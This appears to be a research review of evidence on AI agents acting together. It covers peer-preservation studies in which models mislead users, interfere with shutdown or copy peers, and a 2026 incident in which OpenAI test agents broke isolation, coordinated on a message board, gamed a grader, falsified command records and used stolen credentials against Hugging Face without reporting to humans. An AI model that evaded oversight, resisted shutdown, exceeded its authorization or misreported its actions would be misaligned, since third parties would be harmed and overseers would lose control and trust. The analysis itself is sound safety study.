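These results matter for plans that rely on AI systems to monitor one another, because even monitors from different companies may miss the same thing. But a shared misunderstanding of Colombian law doesn't show that models would all choose to seek power in the same circumstances. Nobody has measured how closely models agree when choosing whether to seek power.

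Acting alike can also hurt the agents themselves. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They all flooded it with automated requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. Ruthenis expects powerful agents that reason alike to see that they should cooperate. These agents behaved alike and still defected, although much more capable ones might not.

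### Protecting other AI systems from shutdown

The experiments that come closest to showing loyalty test "peer preservation", in which a model protects another model from shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another AI system but never asked it to protect that system. All eight models sometimes disobeyed their users to protect the other system, for example by giving misleading answers, interfering with the shutdown or trying to copy it elsewhere.

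The game's rewards do not explain this behaviour, since no instruction or assigned goal called for it. The history the researchers supplied did have an effect, as models protected cooperative peers more often. The highest rate in any condition was 99 percent of trials. Models also protected some peers that they recognised as uncooperative. Potter and colleagues also found that models resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

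A second study reportedly found a lower rate. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language news item based on a report in the German newspaper *Bild*, researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford asked agents to supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 percent of cases, and some gave ethical reasons. The account is third-hand and gives few details of the method, so the figure is weaker evidence than the results from Potter and colleagues.

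A model trained on human writing could have learned to protect colleagues, because people often do so in stories and at work. It would help to show whether the model favours AI systems in particular if researchers compared how often it breaks its instructions to save an AI system with how often it does so to save a person's job.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied milder kinds of help in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*. They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven work settings. In one, an agent's jobs filled a shared computer just as a second agent arrived, and the first could help only by giving up some of its own places in the queue. Across all settings, Claude behaved as if it cared about the other AI system 38 percent of the time, and the other four models did so 27 to 32 percent of the time.

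Cassel and colleagues, working at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, also changed the other agent's name while keeping the scenario the same. In a resource-sharing task, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51 percent of trials when it was labelled Claude, but to another copy of Claude in 15 percent when that copy was labelled GPT. Changing the actual model had no significant effect. Claude usually explained its choice in terms of efficiency or its own task, and seldom mentioned the label.

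This is good evidence that Claude favours its own family of models in some situations, which is different from favouring AI systems over humans. Such a bias could strengthen a coalition among copies while making a broader coalition harder to form. Gemini also favoured its own family, but Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families.

Claude's help depended partly on how much other work it had to neglect. When it was monitoring a hostile conversation between two other agents, it always stepped in if doing so left fewer than three other conversations unchecked. It stepped in less often as that number rose towards 200. Cassel and colleagues say their tests can't show why the models helped. A general dislike of distressed language or an ordinary habit of being helpful might produce the same behaviour.

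Instructions can also affect the results. Cassel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined research that would have removed another model's ability to withdraw consent, but the researchers had written the start of Gemini's response, which raised concerns about welfare. In Cassel and colleagues' own tests, the models almost never refused the tasks most useful for AI safety, and none secretly sabotaged the research.

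### Whether models side with AI systems against people

Some experiments compare how much AI models trust other AI systems and humans, and their results are mixed. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which most agents entrusted less money to AI partners than to humans. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that models showed different preferences when asked whom they trusted than when shown examples of how a human expert and an algorithm had performed.

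*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) reports a bias against humans that depends on what the agents believe about the other group. Researchers told 64 agents that they formed one group and that everyone in the other group was human. Each agent then divided a fixed number of points between two others. It could not keep any points or expect a favour in return, which rules out self-interest better than a pricing game does. However, people can favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, so the agents may have been favouring their assigned group more than AI systems as such.

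*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models were especially willing to adopt an opinion when other AI systems agreed on it, although they did not discount opinions that humans agreed on. Letting the models reason before answering suppressed the effect, which suggests that it is more a shallow habit than a firm commitment, but training agents to work in teams might strengthen it. According to the paper, developers say much less about how models should treat other AI agents than about how they should treat users, which makes it hard to tell whether training causes the favouritism.

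*PowerBench* (2026) gave models the same requests from a human and from an AI agent. The models were more likely to refuse the agent, especially when the request would shift power. The difference was smaller for attempts to gain power over a whole society than over one person, because models usually refused to help either a human or an agent gain power over a society. This bias did not detectably differ between models from American and Chinese developers. A model that would protect another AI system from shutdown might therefore still refuse to help it take control.

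## Recorded incidents and field data on many AI agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into part of its systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found a way to exchange messages and divided up the work, although no researcher had asked them to form a group. The case is therefore better evidence of what agents do unprompted than experiments in which researchers put agents together and set the rules.

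The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents’ actions and reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

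### How the message board began

The agents had started communicating two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use of the store made it fail on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with an empty one, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July.

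Within a day, agents were communicating again by a different method. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of this activity was trained while the first board existed. It may have learned then that such notes were worth looking for.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them asked any other agents for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

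The agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within a few hours. They did not think they could use this method, because they had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent the next few days trying to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how it worked. As in the team experiments, greater numbers did not guarantee better planning. More than a thousand agents checked one another's ideas without correcting the mistaken belief that their transcripts would be checked.

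### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the main board opened, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the second agent became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. Other agents later took charge of the attack on Hugging Face and assigned the rest to separate "lanes".

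The agents made up rules as they needed them. An agent could own a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. On 13 July, 19 agents sent 429 signed messages. Signing did not ensure that agents would keep their promises.

The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature. Several predicted from very little data when their computers would next reset, and were wrong.

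Some agents also risked their scores for the group. Certain experiments could disable the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent tried to put off its experiment for two hours, then decided to honour its commitment after another argued that the result would "save hundreds". Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding, although Olson's theory predicts it in a group this large. But many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they thought they had little to lose. An agent with more at stake removed its experiment minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

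### Who joined the attack and who did not

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed on the internet. Only about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack until early the next day, when one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then rose quickly to more than 90 percent. A threshold game can produce such a jump after one visible success, but a simpler explanation is that the discovery made the attack more useful to every agent, whatever the others did.

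The 700 attackers were about 58 percent of the agents that used the board, but the participation rate depends heavily on which agents one counts.

| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the ExploitGym tests | Tens of thousands | A few percent at most |
| Agents that used the board at any time up to 13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack and still active | 533 | Over 90% |

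Most agents in the first row never found the board, so they did not turn down an invitation. The last row best measures how agents responded when they had the chance.

Wijk and colleagues do not trace what each of the other 500 or so agents did. More than 90 percent of the group of 533 joined, so at most about 50 of these other agents belonged to that group. The remaining 450 or so must have left the board before the attack, arrived too late to count among the 533, or arrived shortly before the attack began. Many had probably stopped running by then. Before the attack, agents on the board mostly worked on ways to cheat, and some helped one another solve tasks as the test intended.

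Many of the attackers knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", the program it was supposed to break into. Another reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same thing. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. A second agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account. An agent there vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the email was never sent.

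No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some of these thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

None of them became an informer of the kind Barnett thinks AI plotters would have to fear. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting, the probability of no reports would have been about 6 in a million. Either the chance was far below 1 percent or the agents were not deciding independently, which is likely when most of them are copies of one model. Both possibilities make informers a less reliable safeguard. But OpenAI had not given these agents an obvious way to raise an alarm. Agents with a reporting channel and instructions to use it might behave differently, and developers could test this cheaply.

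### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader, and 89 aimed to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 cited helping their peers or strengthening the group as a reason, and 25 had received an assignment from another agent. For about 60 agents, the main motive was to understand or gain access to the grader. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications carefully.

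Other accounts agree that the agents were trying to get a test result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The agents' attempts to falsify their own records fit this explanation. At least a fifth of them showed interest in doing so, and in 96 transcripts an agent managed to make the record of a command differ from what had happened. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, although some attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. The same techniques could still mislead a human investigator.

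The agents therefore harmed people without setting out to, but unlike the Ice Age hunters, many of them recognised what they were doing and carried on.

### Copies, agents and coalitions

About 95 percent of the attackers ran on one internal OpenAI model, and about 5 percent ran on OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, but that does not make them one agent by Carlsmith's test, which also requires a shared impartial goal. Each agent had its own task to pass. Some put the group's success above their own, while others hesitated or put themselves first. They seem best described as many agents with overlapping interests, because a general way to cheat would have helped nearly all of them.

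OpenAI had also trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. One researcher told the investigators that this might explain why agents followed instructions from the board. If so, the agents had learned to cooperate through rewards in training and then did so where OpenAI did not want them to.

GPT-5.6 Sol agents may have joined the attack less readily than the internal model's agents. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the board. If 5 percent of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, about 35 of the 122 took part, or 29 percent, compared with about 62 percent for the internal model. These figures are rough, and the Sol agents may simply have run at different times or had smaller budgets. If the difference is real, agents outside the main family of copies were less inclined to join, even though the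 same company had made both models.

The incident is good evidence that near-copies with the same problem can organise quickly and that few will object. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems form a natural coalition against humans, because no person was on the board asking the agents to stop, and so no agent had to choose between a human's request and the group's. In Barnett's comparison, smart people do not unite against everyone else, but a few hundred of them might well cooperate if they were all sitting the same unfair exam.

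Agents could also benefit from the work of others they had no contact with. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the package store. Shutting down every agent in a group might therefore not end the danger, because later agents can apparently use the tools the group leaves behind.

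### Fuel prices in Germany

Pricing software in the German petrol market provides a very different kind of field evidence, because the programs had different owners and no known way to communicate. Software that automatically sets fuel prices became widely available in Germany around 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), using detailed records of station prices from before and after that date.

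The economists did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly changed how they set prices, for example by adjusting them more often and responding faster to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. To reduce this problem, the economists predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, since a brand's decision should depend less on conditions in one town.

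Adopting the software raised margins by about 9 percent on average at stations with local competitors and had no such effect at stations without any. The results were clearest in areas with exactly two stations, where margins did not change if only one station adopted the software but rose by 28 percent if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be an extra 2.2 cents.

These comparisons make it unlikely that margins rose just because the software predicted demand better, since that should also have helped stations with no competitors. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. But the economists inferred adoption from prices and could not inspect the programs, and two stations might have bought software from the same supplier. The result fits the laboratory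 findings on collusion, but here real customers paid the higher prices.

The German programs needed far less coordination than the agents on OpenAI's message board, and nobody could have stopped them by blocking messages. However, the extra money went to the stations' owners, so some people gained from software at other people's expense, and the programs themselves gained no power.

### Moltbook and the problem of authorship

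Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, seemed to let people observe agents with many different owners. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while humans watched. Within days, posts about founding a religion and about hostility to humanity drew worldwide attention. If agents had written these posts unprompted, the posts would be some evidence of a shared identity among AI systems.

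People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. In *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the security company Wiz reported that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person using a script.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish those that agents made on their own from those that people prompted. Most of the agents used software that wakes them on a regular schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it disrupts the pattern. Li measured how uneven the gaps between posts were by dividing their standard deviation by their average. Four gaps of 4 hours give a value of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3.

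Li traced six of the episodes that drew the most attention and found that none had clearly begun with an agent acting on its own. Three came from accounts that posted at irregular times, which suggests human prompting, and the others were mixed or had too few posts to classify. Timing is an imperfect guide, because an agent that posts on schedule may still be following instructions a person wrote in advance. Such an agent might be hostile to humans only because its owner told it to play that part.

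The authorship of messages on OpenAI's board is much clearer. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and identified the likely author of 6 more. They could also read the agents' reasoning before and after each message. Moltbook had far more owners and models, so it is closer to the world that writers on AI coalitions usually imagine, but its posts are poor evidence of what agents want.

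### What the records leave out

OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could study, setting the dates and agreeing on seven questions. The questions did not include whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the last two among the things METR thinks such investigations should establish, and adds that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

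OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and proposed that the law require access for independent investigators after serious incidents.

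Because there was so much material, Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Their broad findings are probably reliable, because they rest on thousands of messages and agree with what Hugging Face saw from outside. The counts of motives and objections are less certain.

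Incidents become public partly by chance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the public might never have heard of the message board. Agents that found such a board and ignored it, or reported it and stopped, would attract less attention, so the published record may make cooperation among agents look more common than it is.

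Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. But both models OpenAI identified in the attack were its own, and neither report describes agents from different developers working together. The incident therefore cannot show whether agents from different developers would have trusted one another's messages or taken the same risks for one another.
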